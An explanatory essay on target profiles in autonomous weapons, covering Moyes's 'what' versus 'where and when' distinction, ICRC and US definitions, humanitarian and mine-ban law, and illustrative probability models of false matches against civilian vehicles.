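# Target profiles in autonomous weapons: how a kind of thing is encoded as a target, and what this means for human control

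## Aiming at a place and time, and aiming at a kind of thing

With most weapons, a person chooses the place and time of the strike. A gun crew, for example, works out where an enemy vehicle is, aims at that spot and fires, and the shell lands there even if the vehicle has moved. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes wherever and whenever its sensors detect something that fits a description, with no further human decision. This description is usually called a target profile, and it consists of the conditions, at least some of them sensor readings, under which the weapon applies force. The person who activates the weapon knows what kind of thing it should hit, but not which one it will hit, or where or when.

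*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes, is based on a distinction between weapons that apply force to a "where and when" and weapons that apply force to a "what". Moyes wrote it for Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons and shares its name with the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. He credited part of the idea to the researcher Heather Roff, who had drawn the same distinction in April 2016 at an informal meeting of experts in Geneva. The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

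When a crew fires a shell or drops an unguided bomb, they encode the target, whether a tank, a bridge or a radio mast, as a location and a time. The weapon needs no other model of it. A person has still decided where and when force should fall even if the coordinates are for the wrong building because of faulty intelligence, a part fails, the gun is not accurate enough, or a computer does the aiming. Some shells carry a sensor in the fuze that sets off the charge, but Moyes keeps them in the "where and when" group because, once the gun has fired, the shell's path makes it inevitable that the sensor will trigger.

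Aiming at a place and time does not require knowing exactly who is there. A commander who orders a battery to shell a wood at dawn may have no idea which soldiers are among the trees, but can consider that wood at that hour and ask who else might be in it. Someone who activates a weapon with a target profile has to ask the same thing about every place the weapon can reach and every minute it stays active.

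Some homing missiles fall between the two. The operator selects a particular object, or at least a particular sensor return, such as one of several radar signals on a screen, and the missile steers itself onto that object. Because a ship or an aircraft can move, the missile may hit it anywhere within some range of places and times. But the operator has still looked at a specific signal and chosen it, and if they misidentify it, the mistake concerns one thing in one situation. Moyes therefore puts these missiles in a separate category.

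### Sensing, analysis, force

Weapons aimed at a kind of thing all run the same sequence, which Moyes calls the "sensor-analysis-force process". One or more sensors produce data about the surroundings, such as weight on a plate, heat, sound or a radar echo. A mechanism or program then compares the data with the target profile. If the data fit and the system's other conditions allow it, the weapon applies force at that place and moment. No person evaluates the sensor data during this sequence, which may run once or repeatedly within a bounded area and period.

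One evening, an officer on a warship under threat of attack switches the ship's close-in defence gun to automatic mode. The gun's radar tracks whatever flies nearby, its software checks each track against a profile built from features such as speed and direction, and the gun fires on a track that fits. The officer has decided that the gun should protect the ship from missiles that evening, and can usually step in to stop it. The officer finds out which missile it is firing at, from what bearing and at what second, when the gun fires.

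The sequence doesn't require artificial intelligence, or even a computer. In a landmine that explodes under a set weight, the analysis is the compression of a spring. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, accordingly describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. The sensor, software and warhead can be on different platforms. The envelope may also be much smaller than the machine's range. For example, a drone could fly for six hours but run the sequence for only ten minutes over one strip of sea.

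Several governments have resisted a category this broad. In April 2018 France and Germany told the CCW meeting that the discussion concerned only fully autonomous weapons, which they said did not yet exist. Germany later described these as systems that evaluate a changing situation without pre-defined goals and use reasoning to choose a course of action. Switzerland disagreed in August 2018, arguing that a weapon could be very simple in design and still highly autonomous in its critical functions. Moyes also favoured the broad category. He suspected that some states were worried about weapons they already owned, and he objected that they were subdividing a category before anyone had described it.

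The broad category is more useful for understanding control. The sequence itself leaves the commander not knowing where or when the weapon will apply force, whether a spring or a neural network does the analysis. The type of analysis does affect how well anyone can predict what will set the weapon off, and Moyes grants that this difference matters.

Armed forces want such weapons because aimed weapons cannot do certain jobs. A commander who knows that enemy armour is somewhere in a valley, but not where, has no point to aim at, and a weapon with a target profile does not need one. It can also wait for a target that has not yet arrived, for much longer than a gun crew could stay in place or awake. When many missiles approach a ship at once, a person who had to approve each shot would be too slow. Moyes adds that a weapon able to find its target may hit more precisely, or need less force, than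 one that has to saturate an area.

According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator supervising them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they caused led states to restrict them and to agree to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees the limits on other autonomous weapons loosening as militaries use AI in targeting, develop swarms and buy loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. In a clear sign of demand, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, meant to consolidate and strengthen the country's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

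### Two working definitions

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. "Without human intervention" means that, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike, based on a generalised target profile such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The definition includes mines, close-in defence guns and some loitering munitions. It excludes autonomy in navigation alone, "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined, and decision support systems (software that helps a person decide what to attack).

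On this account, the human's role ends at activation. The user decides to launch the weapon and must judge beforehand whether the strikes it may carry out would be lawful. According to the ICRC, the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or the precise time or place of the strike.

The other widely used definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch and override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text kept the old definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator". This change seems to make little difference, since the directive also defines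 an operator as a person.

The US Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to strike only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The department therefore draws almost the same distinction as Moyes, between selecting an object and describing a kind of object.

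Fire-and-forget missiles are hard to place on either side of that line. The U.S. Department of Defense treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile towards a crowded stretch of sea without selecting a particular ship, the seeker would be matching a kind of thing. The classification therefore depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how engineers built it, which complicates regulation based on a list of products.

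The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". A weapon must also finish its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, except for a few exempt uses. One exemption covers supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided the targets are equipment and not people. The directive bans no type of weapon, although, as Lawfare points out, many people inside and outside the department have believed that it does.

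The two definitions differ in two ways. The directive does not apply to mines, so American policy on autonomy does not cover the oldest and most common weapons of this type. And while the ICRC places the decisive human judgement just before activation, the directive does not specify when the judgement has to happen or what it has to be about. A person could exercise it while designing the weapon, while planning the operation, or while supervising the weapon, ready to override it.

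In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the US Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026) argues that the directive's definition should cover the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone or munition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a lighter revision. The sequence of sensing, analysis and force helps to decide when such software is part of an autonomous weapon. If a program proposes a target and a person actually assesses the underlying information before anyone fires, human judgement interrupts the sequence. If a strike follows without that assessment, the program is the analysis step of an autonomous weapon, wherever it runs.

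### The rules of war that apply

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers autonomous weapons through its general rules on attacks, though it has no rules specific to them as a class. The main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and customary law contains most of the same rules.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship meets this test by its nature, but a farmhouse meets it only under particular conditions, such as while troops are firing from it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attack that nobody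 has directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate, and the law forbids it.

Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule requires comparing two quantities that nobody can measure on a common scale, and both depend on what is near the target when the strike happens.

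The rules on precautions apply to the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and they must aim to spare civilians when choosing weapons and methods. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The law also protects fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which covers the wounded, the sick and those who are surrendering. A soldier can become *hors de combat* within seconds, with no change of uniform or equipment.

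All of these duties fall on people. Moyes stressed this in an earlier Article 36 paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), quoting the international lawyer Marco Sassòli: "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law." A weapon built to strike the heat patterns of armoured vehicles carries out a process, but it does not apply the principle of distinction, however well it performs. A commander has to anticipate the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful.

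### Two questions about control

Weapons aimed at a kind of thing raise two questions when considered alongside these rules, and both are central to Moyes's 2019 paper. How may a thing be encoded as a target? How can anyone keep sufficient control when the place and time of the strike are unknown?

A commander thinks of "enemy tanks", but the weapon holds only what a sensor can measure, so somebody has to encode the idea by choosing measurements to represent it. Those measurements may fit enemy tanks well or badly, and the commander may not understand what else they fit. Some encodings might be unacceptable however accurate they are. Moyes thought this of any profile that describes people, since it would reduce a person to a few data points as a basis for killing.

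When a commander aims a weapon at a particular place and time, the legal judgement about the attack relies largely on knowing where and when the weapon will strike. A commander who knows that a shell will land on a certain crossroads at noon can find out who uses the crossroads at that time. Without that knowledge, the commander must instead rely on knowing what the target profile will match and what is present in the area, and on limits to how far and how long the weapon may operate. It is hard to say how much of each is enough.

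Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and Moyes derived the standard in 2016 from two premises. The first is that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising meaningful control. The standard therefore requires more than pressing a button when prompted, and Moyes deliberately left governments to negotiate how much more.

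## The target profile and its mismatch with intent

Some conditions in a target profile can depend on the weapon itself rather than on sensor readings, such as a timer that has run down or a safety device that has released. In his paper for Article 36, Moyes is a little inconsistent about these. His definition allows them inside the profile, but he also treats a match with the profile and "other system conditions" as separate requirements. The inconsistency matters little, because a timer gives no information about what the weapon is about to hit.

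A target profile differs from the target lists, target categories and statements of intent that planners also use. A target list names particular things, such as one bridge or one radar station, and someone has examined each entry. Driving into the area does not put a vehicle on the list, but the vehicle can still fit a profile, because a profile covers anything that produces the right sensor readings.

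An autonomous weapon contains only a target profile, not the target category or the commander's intent. A target category is a kind of thing described in words, such as "armoured fighting vehicles". A person applying it can use anything they know, including the route a vehicle took or a scout's report from that morning. The commander's intent is more specific than the category. A commander who wants to stop an enemy column before it reaches a river does not want to attack last week's wrecks or a neutral army's vehicles of the same model.

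Official usage is looser than Moyes's. At the CCW meeting in March 2019, the United Kingdom spoke of limiting a machine's "target sets or profiles" without distinguishing the two. A 2019 trade report that Moyes cites describes a US Army gun mount whose software searches the view for "known target profiles" and highlights them for the shooter. These are not target profiles in Moyes's sense, because a person decides whether to fire after the software finds a match.

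### From a kind of thing to a strike

The sensor limits what a profile can express. A designer who has only a pressure plate can specify only a weight, and no weight corresponds to "soldier" or "enemy". *What is a landmine*, from the campaign group ICBL-CMC, likewise says that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier's footstep from a child's.

Within that limit, designers of very different weapons go through the same steps. They start with the kind of thing they want to hit and ask which of its features the sensor can detect. They choose one or more of those features as proxies and set the values that count as a match. In use, a match leads to a strike. In the podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Moyes described this as several layers of simplification, in which people first translate an idea into a pattern of data and the machine then compares real-world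 data with that pattern.

The intended target of an anti-personnel mine is a soldier on foot. The mine's pressure plate can't detect a uniform, a weapon or an allegiance, so it uses downward force as a proxy. The mine explodes when something presses on the plate with more than a threshold force. Moyes uses a threshold of 10 kg in his example, while *What is a landmine*, by the Swiss demining organisation FSD, gives a typical figure of around 5 kg.

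Anti-armour shells with sensor-fuzed submunitions identify targets by heat and shape. The 155 BONUS, a Swedish-French artillery shell, releases two submunitions above an area that the gun crew has chosen. Each one spins as it falls and scans the ground below. The intended targets are tanks and similar vehicles, which are warm and have characteristic dimensions. According to *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), the Mark II version compares an infrared reading and a laser-measured outline with its stored profiles. It rejects any object that is too high, too low or too wide, or that has the wrong heat signal. The submunition fires a metal slug down at an object if both readings fit, and destroys itself if it finds no match. The search covers 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds.

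Some torpedoes identify targets by sound. The intended target is an enemy warship, and the proxy is a pattern in the noise of its machinery and propellers. The designer has to decide how closely a sound must resemble the stored pattern before the weapon attacks. Moyes notes that a profile built on recordings of individual enemy ships could be so finely tuned that few other objects would be likely to match. Such a profile is close to a target list, but the weapon would still attack anything that made the right noise, and it could miss the right ship if a refit had changed its sound.

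The target profile of a missile defence system, such as a warship's close-in gun, can combine a radar signature with speed and direction, because few things other than missiles fly fast and straight at a warship. According to Minor and colleagues, however, missile defence systems have struck civilian aircraft in error because the aircraft also fitted the profile. Minor called this unusual, since crews normally run these systems under tight limits of time and space.

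### Two overlapping sets

Moyes draws the relation between a profile and its purpose as two overlapping circles, one for the intended targets and one for the things that match the profile. Where the circles overlap, the weapon works as intended. Things that match the profile but are not intended targets are false matches, and the weapon will strike them if it encounters them. Intended targets that do not match the profile are missed matches, and the weapon will not strike them. The weapon cannot distinguish a false match from a correct one because both produce the same readings.

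The sensors and thresholds fix the boundary of M, though it varies somewhat with weather and viewing angle. The boundary of I depends on what the user wants to hit, so the same weapon can have different false matches for different users. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that matches the heat of vehicle engines in general. If a commander uses it against enemy armoured vehicles, every civilian lorry in the area becomes a false match. He thinks it would be "wholly unsatisfactory" for that commander to plead afterwards that they did not know the profile included lorries.

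The designer and the commander can also want different things. The designer of an anti-personnel mine wants it to explode under a person, so a child who steps on it is a correct match. The commander wants to stop enemy soldiers, so for the commander the child is a false match, as is a farmer or a cow. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports an annual count of 6,929 people killed or wounded by landmines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. These figures can't isolate the effect of the profile, because they include ordnance that failed to explode when it should have, and they depend heavily on where mines lie and for how long.

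An anti-vehicle mine can use the same kind of sensor with a higher threshold, about 150 kg in Moyes's example. Anything that presses hard enough to set it off would also set off the 10 kg mine, so the anti-vehicle mine's M lies entirely inside the 10 kg mine's M. In practice, a weapon against vehicles differs from a weapon against people by one number and a larger charge. Real thresholds vary. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) listed one Argentine mine at 150 to 250 kg and another at 300 kg, and found that Brazil and Bulgaria reportedly stockpiled anti-vehicle mines that could explode below 150 kg. Moyes put typical thresholds at "30, 50 kilograms or more" in the podcast.

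A person on foot can exceed the 150 kg threshold, though hardly anyone weighs that much, because a pressure plate measures force, and a body landing on it pushes much harder than the same body standing still. In 2001 the British charity Landmine Action investigated this with sports biomechanics researchers at Loughborough University. They found that a person who is running, skipping or getting down from a truck can exert forces well above the equivalent of 150 kg, and that a skipping child can do so quite easily. A 40 kg child would reach the threshold with a peak force of just under four times their body weight. Whether a particular mine would explode under such a step also depends on how its plate takes up the load, but the result removes the reason for assuming that a 150 kg threshold separates people from vehicles.

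### Narrow profiles and loose ones

If the designer raises the threshold to 300 kg to keep the skipping child out of the profile, fewer footsteps will set off the mine, but some of the lighter vehicles it should stop will also pass over it safely. If the designer lowers the threshold again, both the light vehicles and the child will set off the mine. No setting avoids both errors as long as some intended targets and some other things press equally hard on the plate.

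Designers can also narrow a profile by adding a condition. The first BONUS submunition used infrared alone, and the Mark II added the laser outline. If a weapon requires both heat and shape to fit, M contains only things that have both the right heat and the right shape. Adding a condition while leaving the other thresholds unchanged therefore cannot increase false matches or reduce missed ones. If a weapon accepted either reading, M would contain everything with the right heat or the right shape, and the effect would be the opposite.

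A designer who wants to reduce both errors together needs a measurement that separates intended targets from other things more cleanly. This is the best argument for more advanced sensors, since they allow the designer to relax the cruder conditions without making the profile match lorries. Jenzen-Jones reports that matching is more precise when a munition uses several modern sensors. He adds that recent models distinguish military from civilian vehicles better than the older ones still in service, which have a limited ability to do so.

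Combat results are hard to interpret in these terms. The American SADARM shell carried two submunitions with infrared and millimetre-wave radar sensors, and early versions were more affected by bad weather and cluttered backgrounds. The US Army fired 108 of the shells in Iraq in 2003 and counted 48 vehicle kills. If each kill took one submunition, 168 of the 216 submunitions destroyed nothing. Some may have failed to detect a vehicle that matched the profile, but others may have malfunctioned, fired and missed, or come down over empty ground. The count also doesn't show what kinds of vehicle were destroyed.

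A missed match loses the attacker an opportunity and sometimes leaves their own troops exposed, while a false match may kill a bystander. Armed forces also have a practical reason to avoid false matches, which waste ammunition. In 2002 a SADARM shell cost an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 dollars, and Jenzen-Jones writes that profile matching is partly meant to save such munitions for the most valuable targets. Some buyers, however, want a wider profile that includes unarmoured vehicles or even people. Moyes accepts that crude profiles have uses, but argues that they may need stricter control over where and when the weapon operates.

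The XM204, a current American mine, shows how much the surroundings affect matching. It sits above ground, detects and tracks vehicles by itself, and launches a submunition that attacks from above. *Terrain Shaping Obstacles (TSO)*, by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes trials in the summer of 2022 in which soldiers placed the mine where it could not track enemy vehicles. Their training had not properly explained how terrain affects the sensors. The missed matches resulted from this placement rather than from the profile stored in the weapon. The office also judged the test programme inadequate to establish how well the mine works across different terrain, weather and battlefield conditions.

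The US Army then cleared the XM204 for release in September 2025 and chose a cavalry regiment in Germany as the first unit to receive it, according to Chambers and Dawoud (2025), in *Army's XM204 terrain-shaping munition set for fielding in Europe*. Public sources are less clear about what the mine will match. DOT&E describes its targets as heavy and light tracked vehicles. The maker's brochure, Textron Systems' *XM204 Close Terrain Shaping Obstacles*, also advertises it for heavy wheeled vehicles, which are much harder to distinguish from civilian lorries. An unofficial database, ArmsNet's *XM204 Top Attack Munition*, assumes with little support that the mine combines acoustic, seismic and magnetic sensors. That would make it a modern example of a mine that detects engine noise and ground vibration.

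Governments have sometimes summed up a profile's performance in one figure. In a 2003 working paper that Moyes quotes, Russia stated that modern anti-vehicle mines could classify their target "with a probability exceeding 0.95". This figure does not separate false matches from missed ones. A commander would need to know both rates and what else was in the area.

### How mine law regulates profiles

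Negotiators have argued about profiles for decades without using the term. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Landmine Monitor explains that the treaty bans mines that their victims set off, but allows the use of some mines that a person fires by remote control. The explosive can be the same in both cases, but the ban applies to letting a sensor reading trigger it.

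The word "designed" has caused most of the trouble, because it refers to what the maker intended, while a fuze responds to whatever it can sense. For example, an anti-handling device sets off an anti-vehicle mine when somebody tampers with it, and the treaty does not class a mine as anti-personnel merely because it has such a device. The treaty's definition of the device refers to intentional attempts to disturb the mine, but the device detects only the disturbance. It responds in the same way to an enemy engineer and to a farmer who catches the mine with a hoe.

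Sensitive fuzes raise the same problem. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) holds that if a person's unintentional act can set off an anti-vehicle mine, the mine is an anti-personnel mine and the treaty bans it. Its opponents go by the purpose the mine was made for. The ICBL therefore classifies a mine by M, while its opponents classify it by I.

Technical experts reviewed the fuzes one by one at a seminar hosted by the ICRC in March 2001. The table follows Human Rights Watch's account of the experts' advice.

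| Fuze | What it responds to | How a person might set it off | What the experts advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Downward force | A running or jumping step | A minimum of 150 kg, or a load spread over a significant area |
| Tripwire | A pull on a wire | Walking into it | Treat the mine as anti-personnel if this is the only trigger |
| Breakwire | A wire or optical fibre breaking | Walking through it | Never use it as the only trigger |
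| Tilt rod | A light sideways push | Brushing against it | Replace it with a more discriminating fuze |
| Magnetic | Metal, or a change in the magnetic field | In theory, carrying a little metal or moving the mine | Add a second fuze or sensor |
| Acoustic or seismic | Sound or ground vibration | A person's own sound or tread | Avoid it, and design it so that people cannot set it off |

Much of this advice narrows a profile, either by raising a threshold or by requiring a second proxy. The recommended pressure threshold proved too low. In May 2001, two months after the seminar, Landmine Action presented the Loughborough measurements to a meeting of treaty members. Zambia nevertheless adopted a legal threshold of 150 kg in December 2003, banning anti-vehicle mines with more sensitive pressure fuzes, according to Landmine Monitor (2005). The law excludes the most sensitive mines, but a running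 adult can still exceed the threshold.

Treaty members have also classified identical mines differently. According to the ICRC's (2006) compilation of national positions, Canada told the 2001 seminar that its forces counted anti-tank mines with tilt rods as anti-personnel mines because a person could set them off by accident. Italy decided that an air-dropped magnetic mine called MIFF was an anti-personnel mine and scheduled it for destruction. Germany held the same mine and, as of 2002, had apparently reached the opposite conclusion. The two countries disagreed in the same way over MUSPA, an airfield mine with an acoustic fuze. They had signed the same definition and owned the same mines, so their disagreement was over whether a mine's design or its actual performance should determine its classification.

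Five states have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and that Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. According to ABC News, all five were out by late November 2026 and 162 countries remained bound. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that suspension is not allowed. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new landmines.

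The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In December 2025, Hegseth issued a memo that dropped the geographical limits on American landmine use and let senior commanders decide where to deploy "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty also bans. Fewer people come near a mine that stops working after a set time, but while it is live, its target profile is as loose as a persistent mine's.

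### The exemption for munitions that seek a single object

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each, but exempts some sensor-fuzed munitions. British law reproduces the wording in a schedule, *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010). To be exempt, a munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each weighing more than 4 kg. Each submunition must have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it if it fails to explode, and must be "designed to detect and engage a single target object".

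This last condition effectively requires a target profile, since a submunition cannot detect an object without some test for what counts as one. But the convention sets no standard for the test. It does not require the object to be military or limit how often the submunition may pick the wrong one. The drafters wanted to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. Firing at a single object limits the area effects even if that object is civilian.

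Jenzen-Jones applied the definition to five munitions. SMArt 155, a German artillery shell that uses infrared and radar, passes with two submunitions of six to seven kilograms each. BONUS and SADARM also carry two submunitions each and pass. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb, fails on number and weight because it carries ten BLU-108 units that each release four small warheads called Skeets, for a total of 40 warheads weighing about 3.4 kg each. It does meet the condition about detection, since each Skeet uses infrared and laser sensors to seek a single object. The fifth munition, a Russian bomb, fails because it carries 15 submunitions.

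Weapons with the same target profile can differ in legality. Jenzen-Jones points out that the convention allows the shell with two BONUS submunitions but would ban an aerial bomb carrying ten. He also cites observers who call the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, because nobody can show that either one prevents indiscriminate area effects or reduces the danger from unexploded submunitions. That criticism goes a little far, since limiting the number of submunitions also limits how many false matches one munition can strike. A weapon that engages a single object can also harm what is around it. The Skeet's warhead surrounds its main slug with 16 smaller ones, which widen the lethal area around the vehicle.

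The Oxford commentary on the convention, which Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen edited in 2010, says in a passage quoted by Article 36 that SMArt 155, BONUS and the Skeets of the BLU-108 "do not distinguish between military objectives and civilian objects". They are programmed instead to detect a heat pattern and an outline typical of some military equipment, mainly armoured vehicles. The commentary adds that nobody knows what analysis, if any, has compared those profiles with objects in common civilian use. The criticism applies to SMArt 155 and BONUS, which the convention permits, as well as to the BLU-108, which it bans.

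Jenzen-Jones is more favourable to these weapons. He expects them to cause less harm to civilians in the target area than other munitions would, if forces use them with the same care. The two views are compatible, because a weapon that cannot recognise a civilian vehicle may still do less damage than an artillery barrage across the same three hectares. According to the commentary, an attack on a stretch of desert full of military vehicles is more likely to be lawful than one on a populated area where military and civilian vehicles are mixed.

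## How false matches grow with area and time

How often an autonomous weapon strikes the wrong thing depends on its target profile and on how many non-targets it scans. Even a very low rate of false matches makes an error likely once the weapon has scanned enough non-target vehicles.

### One launcher among a thousand lorries

Suppose a weapon that can strike only once flies over an area looking for a single missile launcher, which could be anywhere in it. Civilian lorries are scattered over the same area. Let p be the chance that the launcher matches the profile when the weapon examines it, and q the chance that any one lorry matches. Let N be the number of lorries or, more generally, of look-alikes, which are things that could match but are not intended targets. Then m = qN is the expected number of false matches if the weapon examined every lorry and never ran out of warheads.

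The weapon strikes the first thing that matches, so it hits the launcher only if no lorry sets it off beforehand. By the time it has covered a fraction x of the area, it has examined about xN lorries, each with a chance of 1 − q of not matching. When q is small, the chance that none of them matched is very nearly e^(−mx), where e is about 2.718. The launcher is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search. The chance that the weapon gets there with its warhead unused is therefore the average of e^(−mx) as x runs from 0 to 1, which is (1 − e^(−m))/m. The launcher must then match the profile, so the chance of striking the right object is:

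p × (1 − e^(−m)) / m

The weapon strikes nothing if neither the launcher nor any lorry matches, which has a chance of (1 − p) × e^(−m). It strikes a lorry in all cases except this one and those in which it strikes the launcher. The illustrative figures below assume that p is 0.9 and do not describe any real weapon.

| Lorries (N) | Chance that a lorry matches (q) | Expected false matches (m) | Strikes the launcher | Strikes a lorry | Strikes nothing |
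|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% |

With 1,000 lorries and a q of 0.001, the profile rejects 999 lorries in every 1,000, yet the weapon still hits a lorry about two times in five. If the commander is less sure where the launcher is and doubles the search area, the number of lorries doubles, and the weapon becomes more likely to hit a lorry than the launcher.

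Making the weapon better at recognising launchers hardly helps. Even if p were 1, the weapon would hit the launcher 63% of the time and a lorry 37% of the time, because most of the failures happen before it reaches the launcher. The table also assumes that the launcher is there. If the launcher had driven away an hour before the weapon arrived, the chance of hitting a lorry in the first case would rise from 39% to 63%.

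The number of real targets also matters. With an average of ten launchers among the same 1,000 lorries, a weapon using the same profile would hit a launcher about 90% of the time and a lorry about 10% of the time. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect, and it appears wherever people search for something rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which covers screening populations for suspects, finds that a flag becomes less reliable once there are about as many expected false matches as expected true ones. The first row of the table has 1 expected false match and 0.9 expected true matches.

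### The research on wide area search munitions

This model comes from the Air Force Institute of Technology, a US Air Force graduate school. In the early 2000s, David Jacques, Meir Pachter and their students studied wide area search munitions, which are small expendable aircraft that search an area, classify what they find and dive onto anything they classify as a target. B. O. Koopman had laid the foundations of search theory in the 1940s during the hunt for U-boats, but the earlier theory did not cover a searcher that destroys itself on its first attack, so that each false match also ends the search.

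Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, derived the chance of reaching the target in the way described above. He combined the density of look-alikes with the chance of matching one into a "false target attack rate" per square kilometre, and reported that earlier analyses had found this rate to be the most critical factor in a munition's success. In his example of a 50 square kilometre search, success fell rapidly once the rate passed 0.01 per square kilometre, which corresponds to an m of 0.5.

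The rate depends on the place as well as the weapon. Jacques expected it to be much lower for a Scud launcher in the desert than for a command van near a motorway junction. A manufacturer therefore cannot quote one rate that holds everywhere.

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated all three outcomes and examined how strict the profile should be. In their example, with about 25 look-alikes and one target, the setting that maximised hits gave a 53.5% chance of attacking the target and a 31.8% chance of attacking something else. When they capped the chance of a wrong attack at 20%, the chance of attacking the target fell by only about five percentage points, to 48.3%.

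Kish and colleagues also let the setting vary during the flight. If only hits matter, the best schedule loosens the setting as time runs out, because a munition near the end of its search loses little by attacking a doubtful match. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. As they tightened the cap on wrong attacks, the best schedule came closer to a constant setting.

Their most useful result for a commander shows the effect of searching too large an area. In another scenario, the target was probably near a known point, with a standard deviation of 0.5 distance units, but the munition searched out to a radius of 5. With a fixed setting and the same 20% cap on wrong attacks, the chance of a correct attack was under 6% at best. A circle of radius 1.5 would contain the target about 99% of the time and has less than a tenth of the area. Searching the rest adds many look-alikes and almost no chance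 of finding the target. Kish and colleagues got much better results with a schedule that switched the sensor off partway out.

These results are calculated from assumed inputs. Jacques checked his formulas against a simulation and found agreement to within about 6%, but the simulation shared most of the formulas' assumptions, so the check tested the algebra without showing how a real weapon would perform. The work also measures military success. A "false target" may be a decoy, an object of little value or a civilian vehicle, and the model counts them all alike.

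### More warheads and more time

A weapon that can strike repeatedly continues after its first false match. With unlimited warheads and the figures from the first row of the table, it would have a 90% chance of hitting the launcher, up from 57%. It would also hit one lorry on average, with a 63% chance of hitting at least one. Two warheads are enough to reach that 63% if the weapon keeps searching after it has hit the launcher. Any more warheads mainly increase the number of lorries hit.

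*Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) works through a hypothetical case in which a commander wants a better than 50% chance of attacking a strategic target and a less than 30% chance of attacking anything else. The analysts try one, two, three and five warheads, adjusting the profile's strictness, and no combination meets both conditions. Five warheads do about as well as an unlimited number. The commander has to accept a higher risk of attacking something else, accept a lower chance of success, or change the operation.

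A weapon flying over parked vehicles covers twice as much ground if it flies for twice as long, so time and area are interchangeable. When a weapon waits in one place, the traffic comes to it, and N is the number of lorries present at the start plus the number that arrive each hour multiplied by the hours. On a road that carries 50 lorries an hour, 1,000 lorries will have passed a mine after 20 hours. If the mine's q is 0.001 and the launcher comes past at that moment, there is only a 37% chance that the mine has not already exploded under a lorry. After a week, 8,400 lorries have passed, and the chance that none has set the mine off is about 1 in 4,400.

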